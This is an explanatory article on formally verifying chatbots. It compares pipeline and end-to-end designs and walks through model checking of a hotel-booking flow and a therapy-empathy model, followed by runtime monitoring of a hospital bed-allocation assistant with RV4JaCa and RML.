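# Verifying chatbots: from structured requests to opaque language models

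## How pipeline chatbots work and what it means to verify one

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or voice. Formal verification uses mathematics to establish whether a system obeys a precisely stated rule. Researchers have rarely applied it to chatbots. In *RV4Chatbot* (2024), Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando reported that they knew of one project that checked a chatbot's design in advance, and that they knew of no runtime checks on conversations between people and chatbots apart from their own group's.

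That work relies on chatbots that first convert each message into a small piece of structured data, which a checking program can read without having to interpret English. A language model that goes straight from text to text produces no such data, so it matters how the older chatbots work and which part of them the verification uses.

### From message to reply

Pipeline chatbots, the older design, use separate parts to interpret the message, decide what to do and produce the reply. The design goes back to GUS, a travel-planning program from 1977. According to Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, the GUS approach dominated the industry for more than thirty years and came to phones around 2010 in assistants such as Siri. Many pipeline chatbots still exist. In *Towards the Assessment of Task-based Chatbots*, Masserini, Clerissi and colleagues (2025) counted 5,271 distinct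 ones on the code-sharing site GitHub that use a single framework, Rasa. However, the company Rasa has put its open-source framework into maintenance mode and says it has "moved beyond intents", and a language model now does the interpreting.

Suppose someone types "show me chinese restaurants" to a chatbot that finds restaurants and books tables. The text goes first to the natural-language understanding (NLU) component, which has two jobs. It assigns the message an intent, a label for what the user wants, from a list that the developer fixed in advance. It also extracts the entities, which are the parameters of the request; here there is only one, the cuisine. Intent and entities together make up the structured request. Packt's *The output of Rasa NLU* prints the record for this very sentence. The version below drops some bookkeeping fields and adds a confidence score for the intent, with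 an invented value:

```
{
  "text": "show me chinese restaurants",
  "intent": { "name": "restaurant_search", "confidence": 0.97 },
  "entities": [
    { "entity": "cuisine", "value": "chinese",
      "start": 8, "end": 15, "confidence": 0.854 }
  ]
}
```

The numbers 8 and 15 mark where "chinese" starts and stops in the text. The confidence scores, between 0 and 1, are the component's estimates of how likely its labels are to be right, and developers use them to decide how the chatbot should respond. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three thresholds. If the score is below the lowest threshold, the chatbot rejects the message and apologises. Between the lowest and middle thresholds, it asks the user directly whether it has understood the request. Between the middle and top thresholds, it includes its interpretation in the next question ("When do you want to travel to Shanghai?").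 Above the top threshold, it doesn't confirm at all.

The record then goes to the dialogue manager, which chooses the chatbot's next action. It keeps a dialogue state, which has a slot (a named variable) for each parameter the task needs and carries the values over from one message to the next. If a user first asks for somewhere cheap and then adds "Thai food, somewhere downtown", the state after the second message holds price, food and area, although that message mentions only two of them. The simplest systems ask about whatever is missing until the slots are full, then query the database and report back. If a user has named a cuisine but no area, for example, the action might be `ask_area`. The reply is a sentence the developer wrote in advance for that action, such as "Which part of town?". Some systems use a trained network to phrase the reply, but they still choose the action first,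 and that choice exists as data.

A pipeline can still contain neural networks. In *Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2023) counted 23 machine-learning models in 15 of the components of Rasa 3.0. Some are transformers, the type of network that most language models use, and Rasa uses them both to classify intents and to choose actions. In a pipeline, though, each network's result is a label or a value from a vocabulary that the developer knows.

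### Opaque, random and inaccurate

An end-to-end language model is a single neural network that maps the conversation so far to the next reply, with no interpretation step that the developer can read. It builds the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. In their simplified example, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A selection rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. The model may well answer "show me chinese restaurants" with an excellent list, but the procedure doesn't require it to produce a line such as `cuisine: chinese` first.

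Such a model is opaque in the sense that it has no known human-readable internal record that determines its output. Even an engineer with a complete copy of the network, who can print every number it computes in producing a token, faces this problem. Those numbers do determine the output, but no one knows how to read them as a full statement of what the user asked for and what the model will do about it. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because the explanation is more output and may not be what determined the answer. The definition includes "known" because the model would stop being opaque if someone learned to read the numbers, even if its weights stayed the same.

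Opacity is different from randomness. Randomness enters at the selection rule, after the network has computed its scores. If the rule always takes the most probable token, the same network with the same context produces the same string every time. Most services instead pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly those probabilities favor the highest-scoring tokens. The program divides the scores by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of "all" in the example rises from 0.44 to 0.95 without any change to the network.

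Commercial services' output also varies because server load fluctuates, which changes how many requests the machine processes together. Willison (2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found this to be the main cause. Engineers can fix it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that runs language models fully deterministically, even with sampling switched on, but slows them by about 34%. This makes a model's output repeatable without making the model any easier to understand. Randomness doesn't necessarily make a chatbot opaque either, since people can still read exactly how a pipeline chatbot works if it picks at random among four stock greetings.

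A readable record can still be wrong. Khojah, Berman and Larsson (2022), in *Evaluating N-best Calibration of Natural Language Understanding for Dialogue Systems*, tested five NLU set-ups on ten intents and found accuracies from about 0.87 to 0.92, so roughly one message in ten got the wrong label. The test was also easier than real use, because every message belonged to one of the ten intents. Confidence scores are only a limited help. In a well-calibrated component, labels with a score of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. But IBM's Watson Assistant, the most accurate of the five, was poorly calibrated, and the best-calibrated set-up, one of the two Rasa configurations, was the least accurate.

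An end-to-end model might misinterpret far fewer messages than a pipeline does. But when a pipeline records 11:30 for a meeting the user wanted at 10:30, the mistake is in a slot where a person or a program can find it.

### Checking every behaviour, or checking this one

To verify a chatbot, someone first has to decide which messages and actions to record. Each recorded message or action is an event, and the sequence of events so far is a trace. A property is a precise statement of what must or must not happen in a conversation. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues define it abstractly as the set of acceptable traces. Properties can only cover what is recorded, so if the chatbot never records the size of the party, no property can include it.

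Take the rule that the restaurant chatbot must not book a table before the user has confirmed. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, renders it as

`¬book_table U confirm`

where `¬` means "not" and `U` means "until".

Model checking examines this rule before release, using a mathematical model of the chatbot that consists of its possible states and the moves between them for every intent that could arrive. The standard method turns the negation of the rule into an automaton, a simple state machine that accepts exactly the runs that break the rule, and explores it together with the model. Any run that both allow is a counterexample. Suppose the developer added a way to change the party size and mistakenly sent the conversation from there straight to the booking step. The checker would produce this path without anyone having to think of trying it: the user requests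 a table, the chatbot asks for confirmation, the user changes the party size, and the chatbot books.

If the search finds no violation, the property holds for every behaviour of the model. It holds for the actual program only as far as the model matches it. The search must also be feasible, which becomes harder as the number of states grows. Five slots that can each be empty or hold one of ten values give 161,051 combinations, not counting the stages of the dialogue. This rapid growth in the number of states is known as the state explosion problem.

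Runtime verification checks the trace of the running system instead of a model. Developers usually generate the checking program, called a monitor, automatically from the property. In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) define the monitor's verdict as true if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the property, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise.

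A three-message trace shows how the verdict on the booking rule can change. The user first requests a table for Friday, and the verdict is inconclusive because later messages could still satisfy or violate the rule. It stays inconclusive when the chatbot asks whether Friday at seven is right. When the user says yes, the NLU component labels the message `confirm`, and the verdict becomes true regardless of what comes later. If the chatbot had instead announced in the third message that it had booked the table, the verdict would have been permanently false.

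Even a rule this small is easy to get wrong. `U` also requires that the confirmation eventually comes, so if the user leaves before then, the verdict stays inconclusive. A variant called weak until removes this requirement. More seriously, a true verdict is final. If the same user books a second table ten minutes later and the chatbot skips the confirmation, the monitor will not report a violation. The developer probably meant that every booking needs its own confirmation. That is a different property, and a monitor can never return true for it, because the next event might always violate it.

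Some tools therefore split the middle verdict. In the Runtime Monitoring Language, as described in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025), "currently true" means that a rule has held so far but could still fail, and "currently false" means that the system has yet to meet a requirement. Other properties cannot be monitored at all. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) gives an example that can depend on whether some event recurs forever, which no finite trace can settle.

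Model checking covers all of a system's executions, while runtime verification checks only the one it observes. Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, stress that a satisfactory runtime result concerns only the current execution, and that future ones may still violate the property. For properties in ordinary temporal logic, however, one observed violation is enough to show that the system as a whole doesn't satisfy the property. Runtime verification takes less computation, since testing whether one trace belongs to the acceptable set is easier than testing whether all of a system's traces do. It also works on a system whose insides nobody can inspect, provided the system emits events that the monitor can read. An opaque network can therefore be monitored in principle, but an end-to-end chatbot poses a problem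 because it outputs prose rather than such events.

Testing is the more familiar way to look for such faults. A tester runs the chatbot on a finite list of inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The tester has to invent sentences that trigger the right dialogues and, as Masserini and colleagues point out, interpret replies in natural language. A test run without failures covers only the sentences on the list, while model checking covers every input that the model allows. Runtime verification is closer to testing, and Leucker and Schallhart describe it as "testing forever". Users supply the inputs, and the verdict comes from a formal property instead of a hand-written expectation. Gatti and colleagues combine testing with runtime verification, feeding scripted sentences to their monitored chatbots during development and leaving the same monitor running after release.

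### What a verdict is about

The booking rule concerns which events happen in a conversation and in what order. Suppose the user answers the confirmation question with "hmm, not sure that works" and the NLU component labels the message `confirm`. The trace satisfies the property, so the monitor returns true and the chatbot books a table the user didn't agree to. Establishing that the component interprets each message correctly requires verifying the classifier itself, a separate problem that Gatti and colleagues explicitly set aside. Their monitor accepts each label as given and checks whether the messages are consistent with one another as a conversation. It can require a minimum confidence score, but a wrong label can have a high score.

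Checking whether a chatbot's replies are true is a separate task. A chatbot can confirm every booking and classify every message correctly, yet still recommend a restaurant that has closed because its database is out of date. Gatti and colleagues exclude chatbots that only look up answers, because the correctness of those chatbots depends on the search engine behind them. For a pipeline chatbot, the work can be divided among people, with one auditing the database and stock replies, another measuring the classifier's accuracy and a third verifying the order of events. An end-to-end language model interprets the message, chooses a response and supplies the facts in one computation, so its developer has no separate parts to check individually.

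## Model checking a conversation design: hotel booking and therapy chatbots

Researchers tried formal methods on spoken dialogue systems some years before text chatbots. *Formalising control in robust spoken dialogue systems* describes how to specify and verify a dialogue manager in Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a mathematical language for programs that interact by exchanging events. The intended uses included cars and robots that a person and a machine control together.

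*Analysing Interactive Voice Services* (Turner, 2004) covers telephone services that let callers speak their choices instead of pressing keys. A designer draws the service as a diagram in a notation called CRESS, and software translates the diagram into LOTOS, a formal language for describing the order of events. Standard model checkers could not handle the LOTOS description because its state space is usually infinite. The events carry arbitrary text, such as the caller's words, and the dialogue can keep returning to an earlier point.

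Turner used observer processes instead. An observer is an extra process that takes part in every event of the model and blocks any event that would break a chosen rule. The model can't proceed without the observer, so a violation halts it, and the search tool prints the events that led there. In one test, on a service for donating to charity by phone, the observer allowed the service to ask the same question at most three times. The tool searched to a depth of 15 events and found several sequences that hit the limit. In one of them, the caller presses an invalid key, triggers an invalid event, and then names a charity that isn't on the list, and the service is about to ask "Which charity?" for the fourth time. Nothing in the design ends this loop. A search like this can prove that a fault exists, but it can't rule out faults that take more than 15 events to reach.

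Both kinds of infinity are easier to avoid with a pipeline chatbot. If the model records only the intent of each message, not its words, a short list of labels replaces the unlimited set of sentences. If returning to an earlier question also returns the model to an earlier state, a loop adds no new states. The resulting model is often small enough to search completely.

### Finding a dead end in a hotel booking

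Silva, Rodrigues and Canedo (2023), in *A Modeling Strategy for the Verification of Context-Oriented Chatbot Conversational Flows*, model chatbots in UPPAAL, an established model checker. They argue that a chatbot whose behaviour depends on context has too many branches for testers to cover, and that a model checker can find design flaws before anyone builds the chatbot. Their method uses templates and a mapping from chatbot elements to UPPAAL model elements, and they tried it on a hotel-booking chatbot. Gatti and colleagues knew of no other design-time project, although *An ontology-based chatbot for crises management* (2020) had already used UPPAAL on the state machine of a coronavirus chatbot.

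UPPAAL models are networks of timed automata, which *Contract-based Verification of Digital Twins* (2025) describes as finite-state machines with real-valued clocks. An automaton waits in locations and moves between them along edges. An edge can have a condition for taking it, and two automata can move together on a shared event. A simple dialogue model has one automaton for the user and one for the chatbot.

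An intent can then be an event that the user automaton sends and the chatbot automaton receives, and a reply can be an event in the other direction. Contexts record where a conversation stands. *A model-based solution for automated (Re-)engineering of task-oriented chatbots* (Pérez-Soler, Guerra and de Lara, 2026) explains that they control the conversation flow in Dialogflow, Google's chatbot platform. An intent can require one context as input and set another as output. In an automaton, a context becomes a location or a condition on an edge.

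The table shows the chatbot's side of a small invented hotel-booking flow. Each row combines a trigger with the chatbot's response to keep the table short. The chatbot accepts only the intents listed for its current location.

| Location | Trigger | Chatbot's response | Next location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | user: `book_room` | asks for dates | AwaitDates |
| AwaitDates | user: `give_dates` | looks for a room | Search |
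| Search | a room is free | quotes a price and asks for a yes | AwaitConfirm |
| Search | no room is free | apologises and asks for other dates | NoRoom |
| AwaitConfirm | user: `confirm` | books the room | Booked |
| AwaitConfirm | user: `deny` | asks for other dates | AwaitDates |

Exploring this by hand takes four steps. The first move leads from Start to AwaitDates, and the second leads to Search. The third leads to either AwaitConfirm or NoRoom, because the model doesn't specify whether a room is free and the checker has to try both. The fourth leads from AwaitConfirm to Booked or back to AwaitDates, which the search has already visited. NoRoom has no outgoing move. The chatbot has just asked for other dates, but it can't accept the answer because the developer allowed `give_dates` only in AwaitDates. A tester who always picked dates with free rooms would miss this error.

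UPPAAL can find this automatically. According to *UPPAAi* (2026), UPPAAL's queries cover reachability, safety, liveness and freedom from deadlock, which is a state with no way forward. The query `A[] not deadlock` means no run ever gets stuck. It fails here, but it would also fail in a correct design, because Booked has no outgoing edge either. The designer has to write `A[] (deadlock imply Booked)`, which allows the conversation to stop only after a booking. The checker then reports the path through NoRoom as a counterexample. Sending that row to AwaitDates instead fixes the problem.

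The deadlock query could miss the same fault in a more realistic model. Many chatbots have a fallback intent for messages that match nothing else, and Dialogflow sets one up by default. With a fallback, NoRoom gets an edge back to itself, on which the chatbot apologises for not understanding. The deadlock query then passes because there is always a next move, but the user still can't book. The query `E<> Booked`, which tests whether at least one run reaches a booking, also passes, because the branch with a free room works. `A<> Booked`, which requires every run to reach a booking, fails even in the repaired design, because a user may turn down every offer.

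The designer wants a booking to remain possible from every point the conversation can reach. Logicians write this as `AG EF Booked`, which nests one temporal operator inside another, and UPPAAL's query language doesn't allow such nesting. This model is small enough that the designer can instead start it in each location in turn and test `E<> Booked`. The designer could also add an observer like Turner's that limits how often the chatbot may repeat itself.

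Silva and colleagues asked a few chatbot developers with different levels of expertise to evaluate the method. The developers found it helpful for prototyping and designing conversations and for refining requirements, and said it revealed branching logic they could reuse in the implementation. Gatti and colleagues describe the learning curve as acceptable. These few opinions are encouraging about usability, but they don't show how many faults the method would catch in practice.

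Pérez-Soler and colleagues converted 291 open-source chatbots into design models in their own language, Conga, and checked the models against a fixed list of rules. They found issues in 93.8% of the chatbots. Many of these issues, such as having too few example sentences for an intent, matter less here. But 84 of the 151 Rasa chatbots had intents that no conversation flow used, and four of the 16 Dialogflow chatbots with loops had loops that apparently offered no way out.

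### Estimating empathy in therapy sessions

The developer of a hotel chatbot can list every permitted move, but no such list exists for a therapy session. *Do You Understand How I Feel?* (Dettori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds its model from recorded conversations. Its aim is to let engineers specify and verify empathy, which it defines as the ability to match another person's emotional state.

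Their main source is MEMO, a collection of counselling and therapy conversations annotated with the phase of the session and the dialogue act of each utterance, such as asking or informing. They also needed the patient's valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the patient's emotional state is, so they trained a model on IEMOCAP, a separate collection of dialogues with emotion labels, and applied it to MEMO. They also took the typical length of an utterance from IEMOCAP's speech recordings.

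From these labels they generate a stochastic hybrid automaton for each speaker. Every location is a phase. When a speaker performs a dialogue act, the automaton moves first to an intermediate location where no time passes, and from there immediately to the next phase. Both moves are random, with probabilities taken from the data:

`P(act | phase)` = the share of utterances in that phase that perform the act

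`P(next phase | phase, act)` = the share of those acts after which that phase follows

Suppose therapists speak 200 times in some phase, 80 of those utterances are questions, and the session stays in the same phase after 60 of the questions. The probability that the therapist asks a question is 80/200 = 0.4, and the probability that the session then stays in the phase is 60/80 = 0.75. In the model, both happen with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. Splitting the move into two steps also satisfies the checker's requirement that no location have two outgoing edges for the same event.

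The hybrid part consists of quantities that change continuously. A clock forces the speaker to act after a fixed time in each phase, and the patient's valence rises or falls along a curve that depends on the phase.

The next step is statistical model checking, which UPPAAL also supports. The tool simulates many random sessions, rather than searching every behaviour, and counts how often a condition ψ becomes true within a time limit τ. The result is an interval for `P(◇≤τ ψ)`, the probability that this happens. At 95% confidence, it takes about 300 simulated sessions to place a probability near 0.79 within an interval about 0.09 wide, and halving the width takes about four times as many. Finding no violations would be weaker evidence than in ordinary model checking, because a rare failure may not have occurred in the simulated sessions.

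Dettori and colleagues use this to compare three strategies for choosing the therapist's next dialogue act. The random strategy picks any act. The data-driven one picks acts as often as the therapists in the recordings did. The high-valence strategy picks, at each stage, the act that improves the patient's valence most. These are the intervals they obtained, rounded to two decimals:

| Requirement | High valence | Random | Data-driven |
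|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist reaches the "sympathetic reasoning" phase | 0.74–0.84 | 0.67–0.77 | 0.67–0.77 |
| Session ends with the patient in a sufficiently positive state | 0.20–0.29 | 0.17–0.26 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Patient stays in a sufficiently positive state for a minimum time | 0.94–1.00 | 0.86–0.95 | 0.91–0.99 |

The high-valence strategy has the highest estimate in every row, and Dettori and colleagues conclude that it does best on all three requirements. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because the intervals overlap in five of the strategy's six comparisons with the others. The exception is the comparison with the data-driven strategy on how the session ends. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, and longer simulations could settle the question with little extra computation.

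Oddly, choosing acts at random also appears to end sessions better than choosing them as real therapists do. Dettori and colleagues suspect that therapists have aims besides raising the patient's mood, and they plan to reconsider what the strategy should optimise. Picking the best immediate improvement at each stage may not be the right rule even for mood, since a patient may need to talk through something painful before feeling better. UPPAAL can compute a strategy for a stated goal over a whole run, which would at least account for such delayed effects.

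Under the formula for the second requirement, a session fails if it hasn't ended by the time limit, so the low figures in that row may partly reflect long sessions. The third formula, as printed, requires only a single moment when valence is above the threshold and the clock has passed the minimum time. A session that has just turned positive at that moment would qualify, unless the clock restarts whenever valence drops. This may be a shortcut in a preliminary paper, but the tool checks the formula rather than the description next to it.

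Dettori and colleagues compared the model's transition probabilities with those in MEMO conversations they had held back for testing, and judged that the model captures the main patterns with good fidelity. They set out to make the same comparison for valence but discuss results only for the transitions, even though two of the three requirements depend on valence. The model's probabilities also depend only on the current phase and act, not on anything earlier, so a patient asked the same question five times reacts just as they did the first time.

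### The model and the deployed chatbot

All these results concern a model. If a programmer working from the repaired hotel table sends the "no room" branch to the wrong place, the chatbot will still get stuck, even though the proof is correct.

One remedy is to generate both from the same source, as Turner, Gillespie and McMichael (2011) did in *Rigorous Development of Prompting Dialogues* for spoken dialogues that guide people with cognitive impairments through everyday tasks. Mistakes in these dialogues can be dangerous, since someone who puts on an artificial limb wrongly may fall. Their software translates a single CRESS diagram into both a formal specification for checking and a VoiceXML program for the voice platform. Nobody has to copy the design by hand, but the two translations still have to agree, and the platform's behavior has to match them. The platform's behavior is hard to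 guarantee because VoiceXML has no formal definition. Turner had noted earlier that it doesn't specify what happens when the conditions of two event handlers overlap.

Pérez-Soler and colleagues instead extract the model from a finished chatbot. To test how much gets lost, they converted 20 chatbots into Conga and back, then ran the original chatbots' tests on the results. Eighteen passed every test. The other two contained custom Python code that Conga can't interpret, and one of them failed 252 of its 292 tests. The sample favored the method, because only three of its ten Rasa chatbots contained such code, compared with about 85% of the Rasa chatbots in the full collection. A model extracted from a typical Rasa chatbot therefore has gaps wherever the developer wrote custom code, which can call outside services and even change the conversation flow.

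Gatti and colleagues suggest combining design-time checking with a monitor that observes the chatbot's actual behaviour in live conversations. The monitor could check simpler properties if a model checker had already examined the design.

The therapy study has no chatbot to compare with its model yet. In the planned system, software would put the recommended dialogue act in the instructions to a language model, which would write the reply. The verification would cover the choice of act, but not whether the reply performs that act or does so kindly.

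Even a chatbot that matches its model exactly depends on the intent labels its NLU component assigns. An intent triggers each user move in the hotel table, and the model checker doesn't examine the message behind it. The proof that the repaired flow has no dead end still holds when labels are wrong, because it covers every sequence of intents the chatbot could receive. But like a monitor's verdict, the proof can't show that the user wanted the booking, since the NLU component may have labelled a refusal `confirm`. The shortest booking takes three user messages. At the accuracy of roughly 90% that Khojah and colleagues measured, and assuming independent errors, all three get the right label only about 73% of the time.

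Labelling errors affect the therapy model differently, because its probabilities are calculated from counts of labels. The automaton has the wrong probabilities if the annotators often confused two dialogue acts, and the wrong emotional curves if the valence model is inaccurate for patients in counselling. Either error would shift the estimates in the table. The width of the intervals reflects only the number of simulated sessions, so simulating more sessions would not reveal the error.

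## Monitoring a hospital bed-allocation assistant

A monitor follows actual conversations, whereas model checking examines a design. RV4JaCa monitors systems in which several programs cooperate by sending each other messages. Its test case is a chatbot that helps hospital staff assign beds to patients. Engelmann, Ferrando and colleagues introduced the tool in *RV4JaCa* (2022), and their longer paper of the same name (2023) added a log in which the monitor detects a user changing the subject. Two of the authors, Ferrando and Mascardi, later worked on RV4Chatbot.

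Allocating beds is hard because a bed has to suit the patient's gender, age group, medical speciality and level of care, and the patients already in a room restrict who can join them. The chatbot can suggest a bed, check the user's plan, or explain why a particular bed is unsuitable.

### From the user's words to agent messages

A group of software agents acts as the dialogue manager. Each agent is a program with its own beliefs and goals that follows hand-written plans, so it contains no language model. The developers wrote the agents in JaCaMo, a framework for programming such groups. The operator agent represents the staff member who is chatting, and the assistant agent represents the chatbot. The optimiser agent proposes beds, the validator agent checks the user's plans, the database agent reads and updates records, and the ontology agent works out whether a bed suits a patient.

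Dial4JaCa (Engelmann et al., 2021) connects these agents to Dialogflow. It receives each structured request as JSON, a standard text format for data, and adds it to the operator agent's beliefs. One of that agent's plans then sends a suitable message to the assistant. A template turns the answer into a sentence, which goes back the same way. Dialogflow waits only a limited time for a reply, so Dial4JaCa can restart the wait up to three times in a row if the agents are slow.

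Intents and parameters must have the same names on both sides. Namakizadeh Esfahani and Engelmann (2023) describe keeping the names consistent as a tedious, error-prone manual job. If a developer renames an intent in Dialogflow but forgets to update the matching plan, the operator agent may send nothing, and the monitor will have nothing to check.

### From a message to a warning

RV4JaCa has four parts. The first is the sniffer, Java code that observes every message between agents. JaCaMo already supports sniffers, so the developers don't have to change the agents.

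The sniffer passes each message to the second part, the RV4JaCa artefact. (An artefact in JaCaMo is a resource that agents can use, also written in Java.) It converts the message to JSON and sends it to the monitor. Engelmann (2022) prints many of these records in a PhD thesis, *Intentional dialogues in multi-agent systems based on ontologies and argumentation*. With some fields removed, one looks like this:

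```
{
  "msgId": "mid1",
  "performative": "question",
  "sender": "operator",
  "receiver": "assistant",
  "content": { "name": "getSuggestionByPatient" }
}
```

The performative is the kind of message, here a question. Answers have the performative `assert`.

The third part, the formal monitor, checks the record against a property. It runs as a separate program, possibly on another machine, and any monitor that reads JSON can be used. Its verdict is either "violated" or "unknown". The artefact can also save the records to a file for checking after the conversation, which helps when the system has limited computing power.

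The fourth part is the monitor agent, which is one of the agents and is separate from the formal monitor. When the verdict is "violated", the artefact adds this to the monitor agent's beliefs. The agent supplied with RV4JaCa does nothing in response, so the developer decides what it should do. In the hospital system, the monitor agent warns the assistant, which then steers the user back to the earlier topic.

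### The Runtime Monitoring Language

Engelmann and colleagues write their properties in the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which grew out of a notation for communication protocols. Its basic unit is the event type, a pattern of fields and values. An event `Ev` matches an event type `ET` if it contains every field-value pair in the pattern (`ET ⊆ Ev`), even if it also has other fields. The record above therefore matches `{performative: 'question', sender: 'operator'}`, and would match it whatever the operator agent had asked for.

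Larger expressions combine event types. Each one stands for a set of acceptable traces:

```
t1 t2        sequence: a trace of t1, then one of t2
t1 \/ t2     union: a trace of t1 or one of t2
t1 /\ t2     intersection: a trace that belongs to both
t1 | t2      shuffle: a trace of each, interleaved
t*           repetition: any number of traces of t in a row
{let x; t}   variable: x gets its value from an event in t
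```

Shuffle is the least familiar of these. Suppose `t1` is a question and answer between two agents, and `t2` is a question and answer between two others. The sequence `t1 t2` requires the first exchange to finish before the second starts, while the shuffle accepts all six orders in which each answer comes after its own question. Intersection can enforce several rules on the same trace.

In Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), a variable takes its value from the first event that matches it and keeps that value. If `x` becomes "operator" when a question arrives, a later pattern with `receiver: x` matches only messages to the operator agent. *An introductory guide to RML* also describes a filter, `e >> t`, which applies `t` only to events of type `e` and ignores the rest.

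RV4JaCa reports both of RML's provisional verdicts, "currently true" and "currently false", as "unknown", so an unanswered question doesn't trigger a warning by itself. The monitor reports a violation only when another message arrives in place of the answer.

### Answering before asking again

One of the two published properties requires an agent to answer a question before anything else happens. With shorter variable names, it reads:

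```
1  question(a, b) matches
2      {performative: 'question', sender: a, receiver: b};
3  answer(a, b) matches
4      {performative: 'assert', sender: a, receiver: b};
5  Main = {let a, b; question(a, b) answer(b, a)}*;
```

Lines 1 and 2 define a question from any agent `a` to any agent `b`, and lines 3 and 4 likewise define an answer. In the property on line 5, the first question fixes the values of `a` and `b`, and the next event must be an answer from `b` to `a`. Because the star is outside the braces, the variables are reset in each round, so the next question can involve a different pair. If the star were inside, only the first pair of agents to talk would ever be allowed to talk.

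The property looks reasonable until one tries it on real messages. These are the first seven from a test session in Engelmann's thesis, in which a bed specialist asked for a suggestion and then turned it down:

| Message | Sender and receiver | Performative | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | operator to assistant | question | find a bed for a patient |
| 2 | assistant to optimiser | question | find a bed for a patient |
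| 3 | optimiser to assistant | assert | bed 402b |
| 4 | optimiser to database | question | save this result |
| 5 | assistant to operator | assert | suggests 402b, asks whether to confirm |
| 6 | database to optimiser | assert | saved |
| 7 | operator to assistant | question | cancel the suggestion |

Read strictly, the property fails at message 2, because it requires an immediate answer and the assistant has to consult the optimiser first. Allowing nested questions wouldn't be enough, because the database replies to message 4 only after the assistant has answered the operator agent. A filter that keeps only messages between the operator and assistant agents would solve the problem, leaving messages 1, 5 and 7, which alternate as they should.

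The performatives in the table also don't match what people would call questions and answers. Message 5 asks the user whether to confirm the bed, but it counts as an answer, and the user's refusal reaches the assistant as a question. So even with the filter, this property only requires the assistant to answer the operator agent. It doesn't require the user to answer the chatbot.

### Deciding what to do with a validation result

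The other property is about the user. When the chatbot has checked a bed plan and returned a result, the user must decide what to do with the plan before moving to another topic. The original takes 30 lines, most of which define event types. Here is the property itself, with more descriptive names:

```
1  Main = Validation*;
2  Validation = ask_validation Reply;
3  Reply = (result Decision) \/ any_answer;
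4  Decision = decide Reply;
```

Line 1 allows any number of validation rounds. In line 2, a round begins when the operator agent asks the assistant to validate a plan, and a reply must follow. In line 3, if the reply contains a result, the user must make a decision. Any other reply, such as an empty one, ends the round.

Line 4 covers the decision. The event type `decide` matches four messages: allocate every patient despite the problems found, allocate only the patients whose beds break no rules, allocate nobody, or ask for an optimised plan instead. The assistant then replies, and if the reply also contains a result, another decision must follow. Any other message when a decision is due is a violation, even a question about why a bed failed the check. That question seems sensible to ask before deciding, and the chatbot's ability to explain itself is one of its main advantages.

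In the formula, a reply that contains a result also matches `any_answer`, because extra fields don't affect matching. The monitor could therefore take the second option in line 3 and stop checking for a decision. It will behave as Engelmann and colleagues describe only if it tries the first option first or if `any_answer` excludes results.

The bigger problem is that line 1 accepts only validation rounds, so a user who starts by asking for a bed suggestion immediately violates the property. Filtering out everything unrelated to validation would hide the changes of subject that the property is supposed to catch. The property needs another branch for ordinary questions. The published code defines an event type for any question from the operator agent but never uses it, and perhaps it was meant for that branch.

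### The user who changed the subject

The published log dates from 25 January 2023. The user asks for a bed for patient 2044429, and Dialogflow labels the message as a request for a suggestion. The operator agent passes the request to the assistant, which consults the optimiser. The chatbot proposes bed 2233 and asks whether to confirm the allocation.

Instead of answering, the user asks whether bed 3134 is suitable for patient 1318550. Dialogflow correctly labels this as a suitability question, and the operator agent forwards it to the assistant. The monitor reports that this message violates the property, and the monitor agent warns the assistant. The chatbot then apologises and says, in Portuguese, that it first needs an answer to its earlier question.

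This is the intended behaviour, but neither property as printed explains it. Both would have reported a violation earlier, the validation property at the request for a suggestion and the question-and-answer property when the assistant consulted the optimiser. With the filter described above, the question-and-answer property wouldn't have reported a violation, assuming the chatbot's proposal counted as an answer, as it did in the thesis. The test most likely used a version of the validation property adapted to bed suggestions, in which the user must accept or reject the proposed bed before asking anything else.

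In the log, the ontology agent starts checking bed 3134 before the monitor agent reports the violation, so RV4JaCa evidently didn't hold the message back while the monitor examined it. That was harmless here because the check only looks up information. If the message had been an instruction to move a patient, the agents might have updated the database before the warning arrived. To prevent that, the assistant would have to wait for the monitor's verdict before acting.

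### What the hospital tests covered

Engelmann and colleagues wanted to know whether monitoring would noticeably slow the chatbot and whether a warning would arrive before the chatbot's next reply. The log shows that the warning arrived in time in this conversation. However, they ran no dedicated performance tests and give no response times. They don't report how many violations the monitor caught or missed, or how often it raised a false alarm. The 2023 paper also discusses using the tool in hospital robots, but only as a proposal.

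According to Engelmann, two specialists from the staff of Hospital São Lucas in Porto Alegre, Brazil, tested the chatbot in each of two rounds. The first round used invented data on 40 beds and 35 inpatients, and the second used real data on 80 beds and 45 inpatients. In the first round, one specialist strongly disagreed that the chatbot's answers were easy to understand, partly because its allocation rules differed from the hospital's. The second round went better, although in that round the researchers typed the specialists' questions for them.

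These results are of little use for judging the monitor. RV4JaCa only recorded messages in both rounds, so that the researchers could test the monitor on them later. The questionnaires covered the chatbot's answers and abilities, but not being told to go back and answer a question. Bed managers might well find that annoying, especially if they changed the subject because of an emergency.

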